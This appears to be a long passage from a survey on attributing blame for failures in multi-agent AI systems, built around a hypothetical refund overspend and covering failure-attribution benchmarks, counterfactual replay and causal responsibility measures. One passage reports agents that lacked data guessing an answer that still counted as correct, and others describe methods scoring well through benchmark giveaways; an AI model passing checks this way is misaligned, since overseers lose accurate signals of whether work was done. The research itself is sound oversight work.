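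However, these numbers can depend heavily on the details of the test. When models read the whole trace at once, Deng and colleagues measured about 70%, while Jin and colleagues measured between 21% and 33%. The studies used different models and samples, but those differences seem too small to explain the gap. Deng and colleagues also converted every answer to the benchmark's own step numbers and accepted any of several official answers where the benchmark allows it.

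Injected errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. If so, success on *Who&When Pro* would be little evidence of success in the refund case, where nobody planted an error.

### What the audits found

Two audits from 2026 tested how well a method could score without understanding the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a crude rule that always names the last step as the faulty one. They mainly used τ-bench, where a single agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. On three of its sets of failures, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, better than any other method they tested there.

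The rule works because of how the failures are labeled. Most are omissions, in which the agent gives up and passes the customer to a human while the task is still possible. No step ruined the run in these cases, so the convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end.

Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to see how often a decisive step exists, checking after each change to the database whether the goal was still within reach. They found a step that put it out of reach in only 66 runs, or 11.1%. On failures of that kind, the last-step rule did little better than guessing. The share of failures with a decisive step varies from 2.3% for the shop's tasks to 87.4% for a newer set of telecom tasks with another agent. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that every failure has a decisive step, even though a model will name one if asked.

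The refund case has irreversible steps, since the money leaves the company. But by this test the decisive step would be the payment that took the total past €5,000, because until then someone could have stopped the rest. Any of the three payment sub-agents might have made that payment, depending on which was fastest.

Models can also score lower because they define a decisive error differently from the benchmark. GPT-4o did worse than the last-step rule partly because it tended to pick an early root cause. When Naagarajan and Streif told another model, Mistral-Small-24B, to treat the step where the agent gave up as the decisive error, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. The model could evidently read the trace but had been using a different definition of the error.

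In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) looked for wording that reveals the injected error. They trained a simple word-counting classifier, which scores each step alone, on two of the eight text systems in *Who&When Pro*. It found the error in 100% of runs from ALFAgent and 95.2% of runs from the other system. GPT-4.1 read whole ALFAgent runs and found the error in only 58.8% of them.

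ALFAgent's runs contained another clue to the error's location, since the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged, those models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

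These two systems supply 57% of the text runs in *Who&When Pro*, so a method that learned only the giveaways could score highly. This makes ReCast's 91.4% hard to interpret. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, which may well have learned something more general.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with natural ones. The word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 tied on it, each finding 82 of 163 errors, but they found different ones:

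| | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

This supports the suspicion that injected errors leave traces in the wording. However, the type of task may also explain some of the difference, because all of AFTraj's coding failures are injected and most of its natural failures come from other kinds of task. For a company choosing a tool, the column for natural errors is still the relevant one.

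Xu and Gao's last complaint is about lenient scoring. It concerns a benchmark called Aegis, which has nothing to do with the logging tool of the same name. A method has to list every faulty agent in a conversation, and its score combines precision (the share of accused agents that are faulty) with recall (the share of faulty agents that it accuses):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

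Accusing every agent scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer counted only if it named exactly the faulty agents, accusing everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. In the refund case, if the research sub-agent and the orchestrator are at fault, accusing all five agents gives a precision of 2/5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 57%. But the accusation would be useless to the retailer, which already knew that one of its agents was involved.

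### Whether the methods have real skill

Several published methods of reading traces do much better than simple rules, so the audits don't show that the approach is hopeless. Naagarajan and Streif suggest measuring this lead by subtracting the best simple rule's score from a method's accuracy. On the short runs in Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while the best published method they found was right 51.6% of the time. On the long runs, always naming the last step is right about 12% of the time, while Luo, Jin and Liao and their colleagues report results of 29% to 33%.

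In their own experiments, however, only six of 30 comparisons between a method and a simple rule showed a reliable advantage for the method. All six were on mathematics problems, and none were on agents' traces. One published method, run with its official code, scored 15.1% on the short runs, slightly worse than always naming the first step. The evidence that methods beat simple rules on agents' traces therefore comes from results that other researchers reported.

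Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. The agent then did 6 to 15 percentage points better on later tasks than it did with the system's usual feedback. Diagnoses can apparently help with repairs even when they often miss the exact step, but blaming a particular company for a loss would require much more certainty.

### What the definition does to the refund case

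Suppose a model analyzes the refund log correctly, and success means keeping the total within €5,000. As the but-for test showed, correcting either the research sub-agent or the orchestrator would have been enough. The research sub-agent acted first, so its choice of policy is the decisive error, and the answer omits the orchestrator, the agent most at fault. An engineer who trusted the answer would replace the policy file but leave the copied limits in place for the next large batch of refunds.

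Which error is decisive also depends on facts that neither agent controlled. Suppose 180 customers, rather than 150, had been due €30 each. Correct refunds would then have totalled €5,400, so correcting the policy would no longer have kept the total within the limit, but dividing the limit still would have. The decisive error would now be the orchestrator's, although both agents made the same mistakes as before.

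Changing the definition of success has a similar effect. If every customer must also receive the right amount, dividing the limit doesn't make the run succeed, and only the research sub-agent's step qualifies.

Chen and colleagues define the task differently. They don't blame an agent for an early mistake if a later agent had the explicit job of catching it and failed to. In the retailer's case, they would blame the orchestrator if the retailer had told it to check the total before paying, and the research sub-agent if nobody had been given that job. This is closer to how people judge one another at work, but it requires a written record of who was supposed to check what.

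DCFA would blame the research sub-agent at least as much as the standard definition does. It scores a step by how much the outcome improves when that step is corrected after all the earlier ones. Correcting the policy brings the total down to €4,500, and correcting the limit afterwards adds nothing, so the orchestrator gets a score of zero. The score depends on the order of the two mistakes even though they are independent, so the research sub-agent would have received the zero if the orchestrator had set the limits before the sub-agent opened the policy.

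The most natural remedy is to let the answer name more than one agent. *ASCon* (2026) defines the answer as a list of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. In the refund case, the list could include the research sub-agent for the outdated policy and the orchestrator for the copied limits. Failures seem to normally involve several errors. Naagarajan and Streif counted the errors that experts had marked in 143 traces from another benchmark, and 81.1% had more than one, with an average of about four. A list of names doesn't show how much each agent contributed, but it would at least lead the retailer to repair both faults.

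## Testing a suspected cause by running the task again

A model that only reads the refund log, as in the method of Liao and colleagues, has to predict what a correction would have changed. Counterfactual replay makes the correction and runs the task again from that point. This takes far more computation than reading the log, but it shows how the agents actually behave after the correction instead of relying on a prediction.

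### How a replay works

The state of a run is everything that can affect what happens next, including the text in each agent's context, the files and the database. To test a suspected step, an investigator does the following:

1. Restore the state from just before the step.
2. Replace the agent's action with a corrected one.
3. Let the agents continue on their own, so that they make every later decision afresh.
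4. Repeat this several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.
5. Do the same number of runs with the agent's original action put back in place of the correction.

The runs in the last step are the control. If the task succeeds much more often with the correction than in the control, the correction caused the improvement.

The retailer would rerun the task on a copy of its systems with a simulated payment provider, so that no customer gets paid again. To test the outdated policy, it would restore the state from just before the research sub-agent opened the file and supply the current policy instead. The total should fall to €4,500. To test the copied limit, it would go back to the point where the orchestrator wrote the payment prompts and set the limit in each to €1,666. Each sub-agent could then issue 18 refunds of €90, for a total of €4,860.

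The second test is easy to get wrong because the orchestrator may write the three prompts as three separate actions. If the investigator corrects only the last one, the first two sub-agents still pay €4,500 each, the total is €10,620, and the investigator could wrongly conclude that the limit didn't matter. Correcting just the first prompt works only if the orchestrator, which can see that correction, also divides the limit in the other two. The investigator has to replace the whole decision, which may span several steps in a delegation tree.

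### Why the control is needed

An agent that fails a task can succeed by chance when it tries again, and one that succeeds can later fail. *Repair or Resample?* restarted 536 failed multi-agent runs from the beginning, up to three times each and without any advice, and 6.90% of them succeeded. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three reruns.

A rerun may succeed even though the fault remains. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the agents failed because they couldn't get the data from the web pages they opened. On a rerun they still had no data, but they answered 30% based on general weather patterns, which counted as correct on the benchmark.

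Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark that scores a diagnosis by replaying it against a control. They call the score causal repair:

causal repair = (successes with the correction ÷ k) − (successes with the original action ÷ k)

Here k is the number of runs done with the correction and also the number done without it. Canale and Soulis use five. If the agent succeeds four times with the correction and once without it, the score is 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5, or +60 percentage points.

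One of their cases produced exactly these numbers. An agent was handling a customer's compensation for late deliveries, and the email it sent at step 43 was incomplete. Several models read the run and each proposed one correction:

| Model | Correction | Successes with it | Successes in the control | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | New email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
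| DeepSeek V4 Pro | New email at step 43 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Different refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The control did better when restarted at step 42 than at step 43, probably because the earlier start let the agent write the email again, while the later one repeated the incomplete email. The chance of recovering by luck therefore depends on where the replay starts, so the control has to start at the same step as the correction.

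Five runs with the correction and five without are enough for a benchmark that averages over many failures, but they are few for a single incident. If the correction made no difference and five of the ten runs happened to succeed, four or more of those successes would still fall among the corrected runs about 10% of the time. With ten runs of each kind and ten successes in total, the chance that eight or more would fall among the corrected runs is about 1%. A retailer that wants to recover money from a supplier should therefore pay for the extra runs.

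### What ReplayRCA found

The tasks in ReplayRCA take place in the simulated back office of an online retailer. Some closely resemble the refund case, since the agent has to find the current compensation policy among documents that include an outdated one. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures, averaging 66 steps, in which the agent rarely recovered on its own. Thirteen models then read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. The software discarded explanatory text from these actions so that a model couldn't write the agent a note with the answer.

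Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3, but none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after Canale and Soulis corrected for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku scored +47.4 at that setting. The ranking is therefore of little help to an investigator choosing a model.

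No model repaired five of the failures in any run. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, and a single replacement can't fix them all.

Canale and Soulis also made one strong model, GPT-6.1 Sol, place its correction at the last step of every run, and its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. Always naming the last step did very well on some benchmarks scored against labels, but it is a handicap under replay because the agent has often already issued the wrong refunds by then.

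Agreeing with other models about where a run went wrong is also different from being able to repair it. When Canale and Soulis treated the step that most other models chose as the right answer, GPT-6 Astra chose that step more often than any other model but ranked eighth in causal repair.

Individual diagnoses were less stable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, its overall score hardly changed, but it chose a different step in about a quarter of them, and its score on a given failure changed by 21 points on average. An investigator explaining a single incident should probably ask for several diagnoses and test each one by running the task again.

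ReplayRCA is good evidence that replay can test a diagnosis. But all the failures in it came from small models working as single agents, so it has no case in which the investigator must decide whether an orchestrator or a sub-agent caused the failure.

### Replaying an orchestrator's instructions

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replayed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. A model proposed where a run had gone wrong. The software then changed the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to a sub-agent and reran the rest of the run three times.

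A suspicion counted as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. It counted as refuted if the agents carried out the change and still made little or no progress. In one refuted case, the model had blamed the browsing agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened.

On 99 attempts at one set of research questions, the replays validated 16 suspicions and refuted 21, but 57 were inconclusive, often because a sub-agent didn't follow the new instruction. In one run, the new instruction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article. The agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page. After Ma and colleagues added the tool, changing the orchestrator's instructions was enough to solve the task. A correction can therefore fail because the sub-agent can't carry it out, even if the orchestrator's original instruction was wrong.

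The rule of two successes in three has no control, so some of the 16 validated suspicions may reflect lucky recoveries. The study is still useful for delegation trees because it found that several different changes could each repair the same failure. In the refund case, too, replay would validate both the policy and the limit as causes.

### Making the same decision again

To correct a step, an investigator must know what the right action was. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that can work without this knowledge. It has the same model make the decision again, with no hint that anything went wrong. If the outcome then changes often, it depended on that decision. The tool can also force a particular action, change what a tool call returned, edit the earlier messages or switch to another model from that step on.

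Redrawing an early decision means that the agents also make every later decision again. Suppose the orchestrator would divide the limit correctly in half of all attempts. Redrawing any earlier step, even a harmless one such as opening the customer list, would then prevent the overspend about half the time. To deal with this, Shah looks for the last step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference. This step is called the point of commitment, and after it the agents are very unlikely to avoid the harm.

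In the refund case, the point of commitment would be when the orchestrator wrote the prompts, if the payment sub-agents always obey them. The decisive error is the research sub-agent's earlier choice of policy. The two rules identify different agents from the same facts, and neither determines who is to blame.

Redrawing can also miss an error that an agent makes every time. If the search tool always lists the outdated policy first, the research sub-agent may open it in every redraw, so its choice will appear to have no effect. Forcing the sub-agent to open the current policy would reveal the effect, but the investigator would again need to know the right answer.

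Shah tested the method only on artificial processes with causes built into them. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the tool identified that step. In another, the failure occurred only when two steps went wrong together, and testing them one at a time produced effects that added up to more than the total. The tool can instead use Shapley values to divide the total effect between the steps. The method does not cover real tools with side effects.

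### Using replay to train a model that reads traces

Replay can also produce labels for training a faster method. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a failed run and the right answer to the task. The model corrected the first step, and the agents continued from there. If they still failed, the model corrected the second step instead, and so on. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the decisive error. They also injected faults into successful runs, and the two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled runs.

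They used these to train AgenTracer-8B, a small model that reads a trace and identifies the faulty step without replaying the run. Without being given the correct answer to the task, it found the exact step in 20.7% of the long runs in Who&When and 37.3% of the short ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, scored 19.0% and 38.8%.

The labels are open to doubt because the published procedure has no control and stops at the first success. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of recovering by luck whenever it restarts. If the procedure tests ten harmless steps before it reaches the real cause, the chance that at least one of those reruns succeeds by luck is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The procedure would then label a harmless earlier step as the cause. The real rate of lucky recoveries may be much lower than 10%, but without a control nobody can tell how many labels they affected.

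### A proposed standard for reporting replays

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026), Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a reporting standard for researchers who claim that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. The researchers should restore a working state, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. They should also measure how well restored runs match the original when nothing is changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this measurement a replay certificate, and they found none in the earlier methods they reviewed, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay. Evidence from a validated estimation method would also meet the standard, so not every incident would need its own replay.

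Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed in an experiment how a faulty restoration can go unnoticed. They saved 24 states in a simulated environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Five restored copies of each state always behaved the same as one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Software draws its random numbers from a long sequence, and the saved states didn't include the position in that sequence. Once they saved the position too, every restored run matched the original.

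The final results were the same in every run because the program kept retrying until it succeeded. Neither checking outcomes alone nor comparing the copies with one another would have revealed the problem.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found similar trouble in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Of 71 failed runs, 42 passed a strict replay check under the recorded settings, and 68 passed when the software reset its random numbers before each interaction. Most of the gap was harmless because it came from expiry times in printed login tokens. But in one case, two restored runs passed every check and then produced different database entries for the same request.

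The standard allows a weaker certificate when an exact match isn't possible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a model on an outside company's servers, and all four pairs of answers they could compare differed. With such a model, an investigator would have to show that restored and original runs succeed at similar rates over many repeats.

They also suggest changing who appears to have written a message while keeping its words the same. In an experiment they cite, models openly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it seemed to be their own reasoning. The retailer could use this test to find out whether the orchestrator accepted the refund list because its own sub-agent had sent it. The standard is still a proposal, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't yet run all the comparisons they designed.

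### What makes a delegation tree hard to replay

Restoring an agent doesn't reverse the payments it has made. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that in current frameworks a restored agent can repeat a payment that already went through. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll an agent back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that companies decide in advance which actions they can reverse, because some, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

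A copy with simulated services avoids new payments, but the simulation has to respond as the real services would have. Up to the corrected step, it can return recorded answers. After that, the agents may make new requests that have no answers in the log. Using the live service can also distort the test. In one replay for *Repair or Resample?*, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

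Testing all of the roughly 160 steps in the refund log, with five corrected runs and five control runs for each, would take 1,600 replays, many of which would create new sub-agents. Testing only the policy and the limit would take 20. Reading the trace is therefore still useful for choosing which steps to test, even if it often leads to the wrong one. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that treats a run as a single chain and repeats everything after the changed step. In a tree of agents, software could save work by repeating only the branches that the change can affect, provided the log shows which agents used which data.

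The model may also have changed since the incident. If the provider has replaced it with a version that reliably divides the limit, the control run will succeed, so the retailer won't be able to reproduce the failure. A company that runs an open-weight model can keep the exact version. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system for auditing harm caused by groups of agents. In this system, replay gives exact proof only if the company has kept the model, the random seeds and the environment, and runs the replays one at a time. With a hosted model, the system provides statistical evidence instead.

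*CoAgent* (2026) notes that sub-agents working in parallel read and change shared files and settings, so the result can depend on which one acts first. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) notes that when agents compete for a limited resource, the order of their responses can change the outcome even if their intentions stay fixed. The three payment sub-agents in the refund case would spend €13,500 in any order, because each had its own limit. If they had shared a single €5,000 limit, the order would have determined which customers got their money. *Repair or Resample?* describes software that records the original order and checks it during replay but doesn't force the agents to follow it. Ma and colleagues left out agents that work in parallel.

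Someone has to save enough of the system's state to restart the task from it. A full copy includes every agent's context, the shared files and the databases, all captured at the same moment, even with 20 sub-agents at work. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes restoring an agent's context and environment together, and mentions DeltaBox, which reduces the overhead of restoring files and running programs.

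A company can instead record every response from a model or tool and feed them back to the agents until they reach the step in question. With this approach, the software in *Repair or Resample?* reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when it restarted the task completely. An ordinary log isn't enough for either method. The published logs of earlier failures contained only the agents' messages, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again.

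### Where a repair would work and where the failure began

A successful replay proves that a change at one step would have helped, but the failure may have begun somewhere else. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or entering the right amount at step 40 repairs the run. Their benchmark counts either step as a correct answer. This suits a company that wants to fix its system, but it doesn't establish where the error came from.

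The step where an error originates is often different from the step where it could be repaired. Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model look for the origin of the error in 88 runs from Who&When, and in 37 of them it chose an earlier step than the one human experts had marked as decisive. A model's judgement is weak evidence about any single run, but the two definitions would lead to different answers even if neither the model nor the experts made a mistake.

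In the refund case, a replay in which the payment provider refused everything beyond €5,000 would keep the total within the budget. That would make the provider a good place for a safeguard, but it didn't cause the overspend in any ordinary sense, and nobody had told it about the limit. Replaying the task can't show whose job it was to check the total.

An agent can also contribute to a harm that correcting its actions alone would not have prevented. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, with no single decisive step. The payment sub-agents are a simple example, since none of them passes the but-for test alone. Du and Chen's system therefore tests groups of actions as well as single ones. Stopping any two of the payment sub-agents would reduce the total to €4,500.

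## Calculating each agent's share in causing the outcome

The retailer could rerun the refund task and establish that correcting the policy, dividing the limit or stopping two payment sub-agents would each have kept spending within €5,000. Those results wouldn't show how much each agent contributed to the loss. If an outside supplier built the research sub-agent, the retailer may want to charge the supplier part of the loss, and would then need to calculate that sub-agent's share. Researchers have proposed several methods for calculating shares, mostly for people, vehicles or game players, and these methods give different answers in the refund case.

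### A causal model of the refunds

A causal model consists of variables, which describe what could have been different, and equations, which describe how each variable depends on the others. A model of the refund case needs variables for the agents' actions and for the money:

```
refund     = €90 if the research sub-agent uses the outdated policy,
             €30 if it uses the current one
cap        = €5,000 if the orchestrator copies the limit,
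             €1,666 if it divides the limit
paid(i)    = refunds to 50 customers, stopping at the cap,
             or €0 if payment sub-agent i withholds payment
total      = paid(1) + paid(2) + paid(3)
overspend  = yes if the total is above €5,000
```

An intervention sets one variable by hand and recalculates everything that depends on it. Setting the refund to €30 gives a total of €4,500, and setting the cap to €1,666 gives €4,860. Nobody can write down a language model's behaviour as an equation, so an investigator would have to rerun the agents to get these values.

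Each agent in the model has one alternative. The orchestrator could have divided the limit, the research sub-agent could have used the current policy, and a payment sub-agent could have withheld its payments. Whoever builds the model chooses these alternatives, and the choices affect every figure that follows.

### Causes that fail the but-for test

The orchestrator and the research sub-agent both pass the but-for test, but no payment sub-agent does, because if one were removed, the other two would still pay €9,000. Under this test, therefore, none of the agents that paid out the money counts as a cause.

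*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines a "responsibility gap" as a case in which something forbidden happens and no agent is individually responsible. In the paper's example, two factories each dump pollutant into a river and the fish die, but neither counts as individually responsible. The refund case has no such gap overall, since two agents pass the test. But a payment provider that looked only at the three sub-agents using its service would find a gap.

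Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper from 2004, use a broader definition of cause that Joseph Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl, both computer scientists. It keeps the but-for test but allows an investigator to apply it in altered circumstances. In simplified form, an action is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
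2. Some change to the other variables makes the outcome depend on the action. After that change, the outcome still happens if the agent acts as it did, and doesn't happen if the agent acts differently.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous.

Payment sub-agent 1 meets these conditions. If sub-agent 2 had withheld its payments, sub-agents 1 and 3 would still have overspent, paying €9,000 in total. If sub-agent 1 had also withheld its payments, the total would have been €4,500. By the same reasoning, all three payment sub-agents are actual causes.

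The second condition also requires that the outcome still happen when any steps between the action and the outcome are set back to their actual values. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw is just as accurate and would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so it seems to meet the condition too. But his rock never hits the bottle. If we remove Suzy's throw but keep that fact, the bottle stays whole, so Billy's throw isn't a cause.

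The safeguard works only if the model has a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. In a cruder model that records only who threw, Billy's throw is also a cause. The same problem could arise in the refund case. If sub-agent 3 had started only after the other two had finished, the company would already have been €4,000 over budget. In a model that included the order of payments, sub-agent 3 would then not be a cause of breaking the limit, even though it would have added €4,500 to the overspend. Leaving out the order seems reasonable here because the three sub-agents worked at the same time.

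### Degree of responsibility

Being a cause under this definition is still a matter of yes or no. Chockler and Halpern turn it into a number by counting the changes in the second condition. If k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on an agent's action, then

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1).

An action that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

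Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. One voter's choice matters only after five others switch sides, making it 6–5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

In the refund case, the overspend already depends on the orchestrator and on the research sub-agent, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. Each of the three payment sub-agents becomes decisive once one of the other two withholds its payments, so k is 1 and its degree is 1/2. The five degrees can add up to 3.5 because each measures how close the outcome came to depending on one agent's action, not that agent's share of a fixed total. The retailer therefore can't multiply a degree by €8,500 to calculate a bill.

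The measure at least changes less abruptly than the result of the search for a decisive error, which switched from the research sub-agent to the orchestrator when the number of customers rose from 150 to 180. The same increase only lowers the research sub-agent's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2, because with 180 customers its choice of policy would become decisive again if one payment sub-agent withheld its payments.

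One drawback is that each agent's figure falls when the work is divided among more agents. With 15 payment sub-agents, each would have refunded ten customers and paid €900. Nine others would have to hold back before one sub-agent's payments made the difference between €5,400 and €4,500, so each would have a degree of 1/10. Together they would still have paid out €13,500, for the same reasons. A supplier that wanted its agents to look less important could therefore run more of them.

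### Shapley values

A retailer that wants shares adding up to the whole loss needs a different measure. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the usual one in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. The calculation adds the agents one at a time. Agents that have joined act as they did in the real run, while the rest take their alternatives. An agent's Shapley value is the change in the outcome when it joins, averaged over every possible order.

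Five agents can join in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The overspend occurs once the orchestrator, the research sub-agent and at least two payment sub-agents have joined, and in each order exactly one agent completes that group.

The orchestrator completes the group needed to cause the outcome in two cases. In the first, it joins fourth, after the research sub-agent and two of the three payment sub-agents. There are three possible pairs of payment sub-agents, and the three earlier agents can join in six orders, which gives 18 orders. In the second, it joins last, which gives 24 orders. Its share is therefore 42 of 120 orders, or 0.35. The research sub-agent has the same share.

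Payment sub-agent 1 completes the group only when it joins fourth, after the orchestrator, the research sub-agent and one other payment sub-agent. This happens in 2 × 6 = 12 of the 120 possible orders, so its share is 0.10.

| Agent | But-for cause | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Yes | 1 | 0.35 |
| Research sub-agent | Yes | 1 | 0.35 |
| Each payment sub-agent | No | 1/2 | 0.10 |
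| Total for all five | | 3.5 | 1 |

The degree of responsibility and the Shapley value can differ in more than their totals. Suppose two errors cause a loss only in combination. Correcting either one prevents the loss, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If either error would have caused the loss by itself, each has a degree of 1/2. The Shapley value of each error is 1/2 in both cases. This division is fair, but it doesn't show whether fixing one error would have been enough, which an engineer would probably want to know first.

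*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes a simulation in which a payment agent never learned that a customer's money had arrived, leaving the merchant $28 worse off. One message had gone missing and another had arrived out of order, and correcting either fault would have prevented the whole loss. Testing the messages one at a time therefore attributes $28 to each, a total of $56 for a $28 loss. The Shapley value assigns $14 to each.

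So far, the calculation has treated the overspend as something that either happened or didn't, but the amount matters when dividing a bill. With two payment sub-agents, the company is €4,000 over its limit, and the third adds €4,500. The orchestrator therefore adds €4,000 in the 18 orders where it joins fourth and €8,500 in the 24 where it joins last. Its average over all 120 orders is €2,300. The retailer could also divide the €9,000 that customers received above what they were due, which is a different harm and gives a different split.

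| Agent | Overspend, yes or no | €8,500 above the limit | €9,000 above the amount due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 35% | €2,300 (27%) | €1,920 (21%) |
| Research sub-agent | 35% | €2,300 (27%) | €3,540 (39%) |
| Each payment sub-agent | 10% | €1,300 (15%) | €1,180 (13%) |

The research sub-agent's share is the largest in the last column because no customer would have received too much under the current policy, whereas dividing the limit would only have reduced the number of inflated refunds. All of these figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and a supplier in a dispute would presumably argue for the column that suits it.

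### Degree of blame

None of these measures considers what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern add a second measure, the degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over all the situations that the agent considered possible before it acted:

degree of blame = the sum, over those situations, of probability × degree of responsibility.

In one example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

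Suppose payment sub-agent 1 thought there was a 10% chance that two others were spending from the same €5,000 limit and making similar payments. In that situation its degree of responsibility would be 1/2. In the other 90% of cases, the limit is its own and its €4,500 breaks nothing. Its degree of blame is

0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05.

The research sub-agent's blame for the overspend could be just as low. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the policy was out of date, and separately a 10% chance that nobody would enforce the budget, its blame would be 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. Its blame for the inflated refunds would be 0.5. The orchestrator had the employee's words "in all" and a list that totalled €13,500, so its blame for the overspend would be close to 1. These values match the ordinary judgement about who was most at fault much better than the equal degrees of responsibility do.

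Chockler and Halpern also consider what an agent should have believed. Judged by their own beliefs, a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame if a patient dies. A lawyer would reply that the danger is well documented and the doctor should have checked. If the retailer could show that a competent payment agent would have put the chance of a shared limit at 60%, the sub-agent's blame would rise from 0.05 to 0.30.

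These probabilities are hard to determine when the agent is a language model. An investigator can learn from the prompt what information a sub-agent had, but not how likely it thought a shared limit was. The investigator could ask the model, but its answer might have little to do with how it acted. The version based on what a competent agent would have believed seems more workable, because people can debate that standard without determining what the model believed.

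### Decisions that depend on earlier ones

The refund case model treats each agent as making one choice. In longer tasks, agents act many times and respond to one another, and the definitions can give strange results. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study such cases in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, using the mathematics for teams whose members each observe only part of the situation.

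In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second if the first goes unused. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance, and the victim dies. Undoing only that act wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. Saving the victim requires two changes, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. A less determined assassin, who would have tried only once, has a degree of 1.

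An orchestrator could benefit in the same way. Suppose it would have raised every cap back to €5,000 as soon as one sub-agent ran out of money, even if it had first divided the limit. Correcting its first decision would then no longer prevent the overspend, and its degree would fall from 1 to 1/2 because it would have repeated the mistake. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose methods that don't count an agent's own further mistakes in its favour, which would keep the orchestrator's degree at 1.

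In a second example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. One version of the Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had gone into the wine and the poison had stayed there too. But the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water. The researchers therefore require that a cause, taken together with any actions that the test holds fixed, include nothing unnecessary. The bodyguard's action fails this requirement because changing only the assassin's action, so that the poison went into the water, would have saved the victim. To handle cases like the assassin's two chances, the researchers also count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined case as in the real one.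 In simulations of a card game, these corrections changed the players' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method. The choice of definition therefore matters for agents that constantly react to one another's messages.

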